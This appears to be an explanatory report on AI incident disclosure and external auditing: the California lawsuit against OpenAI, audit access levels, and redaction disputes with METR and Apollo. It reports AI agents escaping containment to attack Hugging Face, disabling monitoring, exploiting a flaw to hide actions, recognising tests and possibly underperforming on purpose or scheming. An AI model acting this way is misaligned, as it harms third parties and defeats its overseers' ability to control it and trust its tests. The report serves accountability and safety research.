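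There is little direct evidence for the third explanation, reputation. No AI company is known to have written an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Commission's 1947 memorandum on publicity and lawsuits, so the argument rests on the pattern of disclosure. OpenAI acknowledged the 2023 theft and the German wiki incident only after journalists had reported them, when silence would no longer have protected its reputation. The company said it had not disclosed the 2023 theft because no customer or partner had lost anything, which is an argument about whether outsiders were entitled to know. That reason may have been sincere, but it was also convenient for the company, and no outsider had a chance to question it.

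Disclosing an incident does not always hurt a company. OpenAI's post about Hugging Face described an incident "involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", wording that could also serve as advertising. A developer may therefore prefer to publicise a spectacular incident and stay quiet about a dull one that reveals poor supervision. Too little is known about when Meta and Google discovered their incidents to tell which explanation applies to them.

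The episode of 20 September shows that faster disclosure is possible. OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, according to California, although the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. On 16 September, in a new framework for disclosing such incidents, the company had promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", and it had publicly reported the escape by 25 September. One quick report is weak evidence of a lasting change, particularly since several attorneys general were investigating the company by then.

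Companies also had no settled standard for what to report. In August the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) treated disclosure standards as an open question for developers and policymakers. After the German wiki report, OpenAI conceded that its practices "need to expand for this new phase of model capabilities". The lack of a standard makes delay easier to understand, but it also left each company to decide which of its own failures were serious enough to report. Later incident-reporting laws are meant to take part of that decision away from the companies.

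### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing created a public nuisance, meaning in this case a danger to a considerable number of people.

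California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made 27 of these incidents public by the time of the lawsuit, according to the complaint. By that count, the public did not know about at least 53 of them, and the state knew only how many there were.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief and harmless. OpenAI may still have been investigating others, or may have counted several related events as one incident in its public reports. The total could also be too low, since it includes only what the company noticed. In October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring,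 which is a reason to doubt that its records are complete.

Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on the 30th. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. Bonta's office said the known attacks might be "just the tip of the iceberg", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

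OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. The company also said that since July it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* includes the same reply.

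Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI told the state the number of incidents, which it had not told the public, and it has published more about the Hugging Face attack than companies usually publish about a security failure. A company facing a possible lawsuit also has an ordinary legal motive to give investigators as little as it can. If the state's description is accurate, the Attorney General learned how many incidents there were but could not judge how serious they were. The arrangement would then fail the third of the five conditions, which requires an independent party to see the whole record. An unfixed flaw in someone else's system might justify redaction, but it is hard to see how that reason could cover nearly everything about more than 50 incidents.

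If California's figures are right, most of the incidents OpenAI had counted were still not public two months after the company promised, in its September framework, to disclose incidents of uncertain significance. The framework may not have applied to older incidents, or OpenAI may have been slow to review them. The company could settle this without revealing any technical details by publishing the total, its definition of an incident and the number still under review.

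The allegations are unproven, and as of late November no court had ruled on them. California made them "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but may not know first-hand. Bonta repeated the main accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The Standard's *California AG bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

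The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely, the return of money gained through unlawful practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total only $400,000. It might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. Even so, the order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. The lawsuit may also reveal more than the subpoena did, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision.

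### Did secrecy cause harm or only delay its discovery?

The immediate reasons OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face were weak containment and monitoring, not secrecy. An earlier announcement would not have fixed the containment or the monitoring. The second escape came two days after staff had dealt with the first, which was too soon for outsiders to have reacted and prevented it. Before the July attack, outsiders might have watched their own systems more closely or asked OpenAI to stop the tests, but nobody can say whether that would have been enough.

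The stronger argument for prompt disclosure is that developers could have learned from one another's incidents. Anthropic's breaches began in April and Google's events took place in May, both before the attack on Hugging Face. If either company knew about its incidents at the time, a prompt warning could have led OpenAI to check its own test environments before July. If neither knew, they had nothing to disclose, and only better monitoring could have helped. The public accounts don't make clear when each company first knew, but an investigator with access to internal messages could probably find out in a few days.

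Late notice can also do harm of its own. The operators of the Australian portal did not know for about three months that they should check what an agent had read. A thief can use an access key found in a public log until its owner replaces it. These accounts contain no sign that anyone exploited either opportunity, but an organisation that does not know about an intrusion is also unlikely to notice its consequences.

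In the 2023 case, OpenAI's silence left the company alone to judge whether the hacker worked for a foreign state. The FBI was better placed to answer that question, though the company may have been right. The silence did not enable the theft, which had already happened. The public evidence suggests that secrecy mostly delayed the discovery of harm in these cases. It may also have contributed to later incidents, but this is unproven.

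### What a transparency score can measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford University first published in 2023, is the best-known attempt to compare how much developers disclose in general. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products can build on. The researchers give each developer one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing the sources of its training data, the computing power it used, or how it monitors the model after release.

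In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on transparency. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people used their models after release. The large frontier developers scored in the middle, and the researchers suggested that they want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to lead.

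The fall in scores is an imperfect measure of growing secrecy, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Part of the rise in 2024 also came about because the researchers began asking developers for reports, and some developers disclosed new information in reply. The 2025 scores are better evidence of how little companies published that year than of how quickly their practices were getting worse.

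A company could score high on the index even if its secrecy was unaccountable, because the index awards points for publishing information and the researchers cannot inspect internal records to check that it is true or complete. A company also loses a point for withholding an item whether it has a good security reason or merely wants to avoid criticism. Volkswagen could have published a lot of accurate information about its engines without mentioning the test mode. Similarly, readers of OpenAI's 27 public incident reports could check whether each was clear and detailed, but could not have learned from them that the company had counted more than 80.

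## How much an auditor needs to see

An independent auditor with access to a developer's internal records could find out how many incidents its public reports leave out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor works from non-public information. Developers have reason to keep this access narrow, because anything an auditor sees could leak, but an auditor who sees too little can only repeat what the company says about itself.

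### From a claim to an opinion

An audit begins with a claim that could turn out to be false, and "our model is safe" is too vague to test. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes four narrower claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' methods for aligning and controlling it. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal deployment, and that the developer would detect subversive reasoning.

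Suppose an auditor is checking the claim about internal deployment. The auditor and the developer first agree on access, in this case to the logs of what the model did inside the company and the alerts from monitoring. The auditor then chooses a method, such as searching every session for attempts to switch off monitoring and reading a random sample of the rest. The finding is the result, say two attempts in 50,000 sessions. The opinion is the auditor's judgement of what the finding means. Those two attempts would make the claim false as stated, but the auditor might still judge the risk low if staff stopped both immediately.

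A single attempt is enough to disprove a claim of "never". If the search had turned up nothing, the auditor could say only that these methods found no attempt in these records, because no sample of sessions can prove that claim.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building audits around verifying or falsifying developers' claims. This gives both sides something definite to argue about. But a developer can avoid a bad result by not making claims that would fail, which is one reason to include a comparison with outside standards, the second half of Brundage and colleagues' definition.

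### Kinds of access

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and sees its outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each word of its reply. White-box access covers the weights and the numbers the model computes at each stage between input and output. Auditors may also read documents and logs and question staff to learn about the company as well as the model.

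| Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | What it risks leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | That the model can do something dangerous, or did so in a test | That it cannot do so, or would not do so elsewhere | Training data; outputs that a rival could use to train an imitation |
| Grey-box | How confident the model was; some signs of a false or substituted answer | Why the model gave the answer | The same, plus more detail about the model's design |
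| White-box | Whether internal activity is consistent with the answers | Whether the company runs the model as it says; what all the activity means | The weights, if the auditor can copy them; the model's design |
| Documents, logs and staff | What the company knew and did; how far its safeguards reach | Whether the records are complete; behaviour that nobody recorded | Algorithmic secrets, security weaknesses, personal data |

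Even the most limited access to a model leaks some information. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites earlier research in which people used ordinary access to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data, train imitations and defeat its safeguards. Developers already accept these risks when they sell access to the public, so the relevant risk in an audit is how much more the auditor could leak than a customer could.

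How much an auditor can safely see depends on the type of secret. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes diffuse information, such as training data, which is valuable only in bulk, from concentrated information, such as a design idea that fits in a few sentences. A developer can protect diffuse information by having the auditor work on the developer's own computers and limiting how much data can leave them. No technical control can make an auditor forget a design idea, so the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement. By this reasoning, a developer may find it easier during an audit to protect its model's weights, which are an enormous file, than a training method that an engineer could explain in one conversation.

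Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep some of their test questions secret from the developer. A developer that knew the questions could prepare its model for them, and a good score would then mean little. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) look for safeguards that protect both the evaluators and the developer's model data when outsiders work remotely.

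Two investigations at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show what different kinds of access can reveal. After the attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could study what the agents had done. But Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could not run it again under other conditions to see what would have stopped it.

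In the other, between 21 July and 11 August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. Questioning a model would probably not have revealed a gap in the software that monitors it. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs.

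### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problem after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

AAL-1 matches the industry's best practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At this level the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3 the auditor takes even less for granted about the company's systems and processes, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule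 out significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot audits to make them so.

An audit at the first two levels therefore offers limited reassurance to someone who suspects a developer of lying. Only the highest level would rule out a deception like Volkswagen's test mode. An AAL-2 audit could still catch many ordinary failures that don't depend on anyone lying, such as a monitoring system that misses half of a company's internal deployments.

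The levels also do not specify how much access each question requires. A short list of test answers might be enough to answer one question, while answering another might require the whole training history.

### Measuring what more access gains

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this by simulating auditors with probes, small neural networks that they trained to reach an audit conclusion from whatever information the auditor would have. They varied the auditor's access, the number of queries and the size of the probe. Size, counted in parameters (the probe's weights), stood in for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random settings.

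The probes were used for three tasks. The first was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model approves 70% of one group and 55% of another, the gap is 15 percentage points. The second was to catch a developer that secretly answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The third was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie.

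| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction; raw score behind it; three hidden layers | Prediction; raw score behind it; three hidden layers | Reply text; word probabilities; hidden layers at six depths |
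| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, and hidden layers are the stages of calculation between its input and output. In every task, the probe received the layer nearest the output first, then layers progressively closer to the input.

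Access to the inside of the model reduced the average error in the fairness gap by only 1 to 3 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and with the larger probes, more queries reduced it by 4 to 10. A fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to measure it.

Manipulated answers gave the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues measured how often a probe gave a random manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. These average gains bring the total to only about 0.69, so detection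 with full access was possible but unreliable. More queries helped up to around 100 per model.

This task is the closest of the three to the Volkswagen case, because the auditor receives a plausible answer that does not come from the system being tested. Deeper access helps because a developer can easily swap one prediction for another but would find it much harder to fake several layers of internal activity that fit the query. The auditor would still need to check that the activity was consistent across many queries.

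For the lies, Goyal and colleagues used an existing collection of transcripts in which each model judged whether a statement was true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A wrong answer under those instructions counted as a lie only if the model judged the same statement correctly without them. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the probe's score on average, and each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it was trained on 3,000 transcripts.

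Probes given only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access could improve the score much more on Mistral. A regulator that based its access rule on Gemma might require too little access to other models.

Goyal and colleagues also found that one resource can sometimes replace another. An auditor who cannot look inside a model can still measure its fairness gap well with more queries and a larger probe. In detecting lies, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 scored with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing access on average, and could fully make up for it on Mistral. In detecting manipulated answers, no amount of data helped an auditor who saw only predictions. These results give developers and auditors room to negotiate, since a company that refuses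 to open its model could offer many more queries for the questions where queries are enough.

When Goyal and colleagues tested the lie detectors on other kinds of lies, the average score with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one set of transcripts, models changed their answer to a question that could lead to harm. On these, the probes did no better than guessing, scoring 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. More access sometimes lowered the scores, perhaps because the probe had learned details specific to its training examples. An auditor looking for deception in a new model would probably face an unfamiliar kind, so a lie detector's excellent score on known lies should provide little reassurance.

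The audits were simulations, and the first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. Goyal and colleagues knew the right answers and could train their probes on them, but a real auditor seldom has a labelled set of a model's lies. Their contour charts also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates what an auditor could achieve. But a better method might learn more from the same access, and a human auditor can follow up a suspicious answer with a new question, which the probes could not do. The finding that different questions need different access is much more reliable than a general claim that one hidden layer is enough for lie detection, which this study does not justify.

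The study also did not test access to weights or training data, but an earlier experiment gives some evidence on both. In an auditing game, researchers deliberately give a model a hidden objective and challenge teams to find it. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2025 game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in which a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. This result shows that black-box testing can miss a hidden objective. However, the comparison cannot separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, and teams differ in skill as well as access.

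Casper, Ezell and colleagues had made the general argument in 2024. Apollo Research, which took part in the paper, says in its note *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should establish why a system behaves as it does as well as how, and that looking inside the model gives more confidence in claims that it is safe. The results on manipulated answers support the argument, but the fairness results suggest an exception for questions that concern only the outputs.

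### Why a check just before release can miss the danger

A test before release is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would after release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about settings evaluators didn't test. This is even harder when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

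OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo in which researchers trained two models to consider a set of rules against scheming before they acted. The share of tests in which the model o3 took covert actions, meaning that it deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often speculated in their written reasoning that they were being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these thoughts and less common when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

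On 24 January 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo, an outside evaluator, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, followed by another two days later. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, which quotes Anthropic's documentation, the model recognised tests so strongly that Apollo gave this as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment. Anthropic has since acknowledged that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, adds that a model might also hide dangerous capabilities by deliberately doing badly on tests of them.

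When a model recognises a test, reassuring results become doubtful. But if it builds a working attack during the test, it can build one, whatever it believed about the situation. Recognising a test also does not prove that a model would behave worse elsewhere, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming. Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, to deal with the problem. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it carries out such evaluations, but its failed assessment of Opus 4.6 supports the argument.

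An audit can also come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes that testing before release is standard for products such as cars and toys, where the main risk is to the consumer. But an AI model can cause harm while it is still inside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the models in the attack on Hugging Face included a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. An auditor who arrived a week before the public launch would have arrived after the attack.

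Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about the attack. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example whether the company's monitors cover every internal use. Someone who tests only the finished model (the "final checkpoint") learns almost nothing about these procedures.

The finished model may also not reveal what happened during training. Partway through, a model might reason openly about deceiving its developers, then later learn to hide that reasoning. Apollo's July proposal for training-run assessments describes how an outsider could look for this. The least intrusive way is to test versions of the model saved at different stages, which could show a tendency appearing and then vanishing. To learn whether training had rewarded the behaviour, the auditor would have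 to inspect the training data, which exposes far more of the developer's secrets. Apollo suggests starting with the data used between two closely spaced versions that behave differently, or with an old training run that competitors would care less about.

An auditor could also review the decisions staff made during development. Suppose staff notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning and respond by training it on examples with more pleasant reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after twenty such corrections the model may have learned only to write reasoning that does not alarm them. A record of each problem and the response to it would reveal the pattern, and Apollo thinks developers could share such a record with much less risk than sharing the training data.

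Apollo admits that it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody yet knows how much correction is too much. Under its proposal, auditors can work while training continues, so they need not delay a release. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a less demanding approach of testing a model whenever something important changes, for example when it passes the previous best model during training, gains a new tool after release, or becomes more useful because of an advance elsewhere.

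### Who chooses the evidence

Even an auditor with every kind of access cannot read everything, so someone has to choose what the auditor reads. Suppose a developer's log holds 100 incidents, 10 of which would change an informed person's judgement of the risk, and the auditor has time to study 20.

If the auditor draws the 20 at random, the chance of missing all 10 important incidents is the number of ways to choose 20 from the other 90, divided by the number of ways to choose 20 from the full 100. Mathematicians write the number of ways to choose k things from n as C(n, k). The chance of seeing at least one important incident is therefore

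1 − C(90, 20) / C(100, 20) ≈ 1 − 0.095 ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%. The auditor can expect to see two of them on average. Drawing 36 incidents instead of 20 would raise the chance of seeing at least one to 99%. The auditor can work this out without knowing which incidents matter, and can decide in advance how much risk of missing them is acceptable.

If the developer picks the 20 incidents, it controls the probability that the auditor sees an important one. It can choose all 20 from the 90 harmless incidents, or include the mildest of the 10 important ones to appear candid. Either way, the auditor cannot infer anything about the other 80 incidents from those 20. This can happen even if the developer is honest. Staff asked for good examples may hand over the incidents with the best paperwork, which are likely to be the ones they understood and fixed.

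Random selection works less well when the important events are very rare. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which a model had reached real systems. An auditor who drew 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three. To find such events, the auditor needs to search the whole log for warning signs, such as connections to outside addresses, and read whatever the search returns. Random draws are still useful for checking what the search missed.

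Neither method can find an incident the company never logged, so the auditor also needs to know how the company creates its records and whether anyone can delete them. Cryptographic checks can help show this.

The agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 give outsiders unusually deep access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers among the resources assessors may receive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the agreements, under which six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine its four claims about subversion.

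OpenAI keeps much of the control over what evaluators see, however. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that these terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, which was that evaluators would have the same access as employees.

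OpenAI has a fair reason for some of these limits, since an engineer can reveal a valuable secret in one conversation. But a company that chooses the interviewees may leave out the employee with the most serious worry, perhaps without knowing about the worry. A better rule would let the auditor choose names from a full staff list and incidents from a full index. The developer could object to a particular name or withhold a dangerous detail, but it would have to give the auditor a specific reason. It could not substitute an easier case, so an auditor who asked for 20 incidents and received 17 would at least know that three were missing.

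## Who controls what auditors may publish

An auditor who knows that three incidents are missing can warn the public only if its agreement with the developer allows it. This matters most for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer and have access to its systems and staff, because they see so much that they aren't allowed to repeat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the test. A lawyer can check the text for trade secrets, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's image. Under such terms, an auditor could find a serious danger and the public might learn only that the audit had taken place.

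### From choosing the auditor to ending its access

A developer's control begins with the choice of auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic pick their own evaluators, much as Boeing appointed the employees who checked its aircraft for the FAA. Payment is less of a problem for METR, which relies on donations and accepts no fees from the companies it evaluates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR does accept free use of the companies' models. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on its evaluation of that company.

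These rules deal with money, but an evaluator also depends on the company for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

The developer can also limit the scope of the audit. A company that has had both an escape and a break-in may invite auditors to study only the break-in. It can then supply the documents itself and decide which employees the auditors meet.

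The company may have a right to redact the auditors' report, which means removing particular passages before others may read it. A right of approval is broader, because the company can hold back the whole report until it likes the wording. Their agreement with the company also determines whether the auditors may tell readers that something is missing. The company can also end the auditors' access or decline to renew it, and auditors may worry about this while writing even if nobody has threatened to do so.

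### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) illustrates several of these pressures. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it after the attack on Hugging Face. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The seven agreed questions dealt with what the agents did, how they worked together and how they reasoned. Earlier escapes, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a thorough investigation should also establish which safeguards were active at the time.

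The researchers initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts on the last visit. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had published after two days, they might have misdescribed how hundreds of agents coordinated.

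OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work. They agreed with OpenAI on wording to mark redactions. The report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the redactions it notes. The researchers had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private report to OpenAI. The company allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. Readers lost some evidence, but they could see where it was missing and roughly what it had contained.

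The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they wrote that METR depends on good relationships with companies. They said they had been conscious that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and that this had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, some of which were embarrassing for OpenAI. But softened sentences, unlike redactions, aren't visible to readers, so nobody outside can judge how much difference this concern made.

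OpenAI imposed stricter terms on METR and Redwood's review of its monitoring system, conducted during the same weeks. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators expected more transparency in future, but CNA reported that they could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers therefore could not reliably tell whether the summary omitted something important.

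### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR had the same problem at Anthropic, where it spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published its report on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

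METR saw scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and internal staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. These details come from Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi and quotes the report at length. Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and in a few cases refused to supply relevant information.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including a detailed description of the data and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of what might slow further progress.

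The public version still contains some evidence for the main finding. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that combines many test results. The public version contains much less evidence for METR's statement that it saw no significant obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident in that assessment and had changed it several times as it received more information. A government deciding whether to prepare for much faster AI development would want to examine this part of the report.

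METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report and that its findings depended on redacted information, and it could freely publish its general conclusions about risk, according to a German translation of its redaction statement in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. In the statement, METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. METR concluded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Other experts might have read the same evidence differently, so a summary lost more here than it would have if experts had agreed on what the evidence meant.

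Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would give away commercially sensitive information and hand other developers "a roadmap", which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

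The second reason is a real information hazard, and METR's own concern about rapid acceleration supports it. But as with other algorithmic secrets, the commercial reason justifies removing the same passages, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. The case for secrecy is also stronger for more effective research methods, so the most alarming evidence will often be the hardest to publish.

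### The October negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of those people said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

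The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, and secrets can also be stolen from evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed that they had obtained nothing sensitive. These risks are reasons to secure computers and remove specific secrets, but not to let a company control an evaluator's conclusions.

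Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions, a right that METR and Redwood did not have in the monitoring review.

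Anthropic's distinction is awkward because it lets an established evaluator such as METR publish freely but imposes an approval requirement on new firms, which have less reputation to fall back on and more need of a second contract. Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but in October the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

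In a public letter in September, the evaluators had asked for, at a minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access to the developers, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A contract can provide the first two, but protection from retaliation is harder to guarantee, because a company that dislikes a report can choose another evaluator next time and give a different reason. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies also signed in September, called for independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

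### Employee-level access, as promised and as signed

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it would give six METR employees access to tools and systems broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may make only limited redactions, in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and "certain model architecture details".

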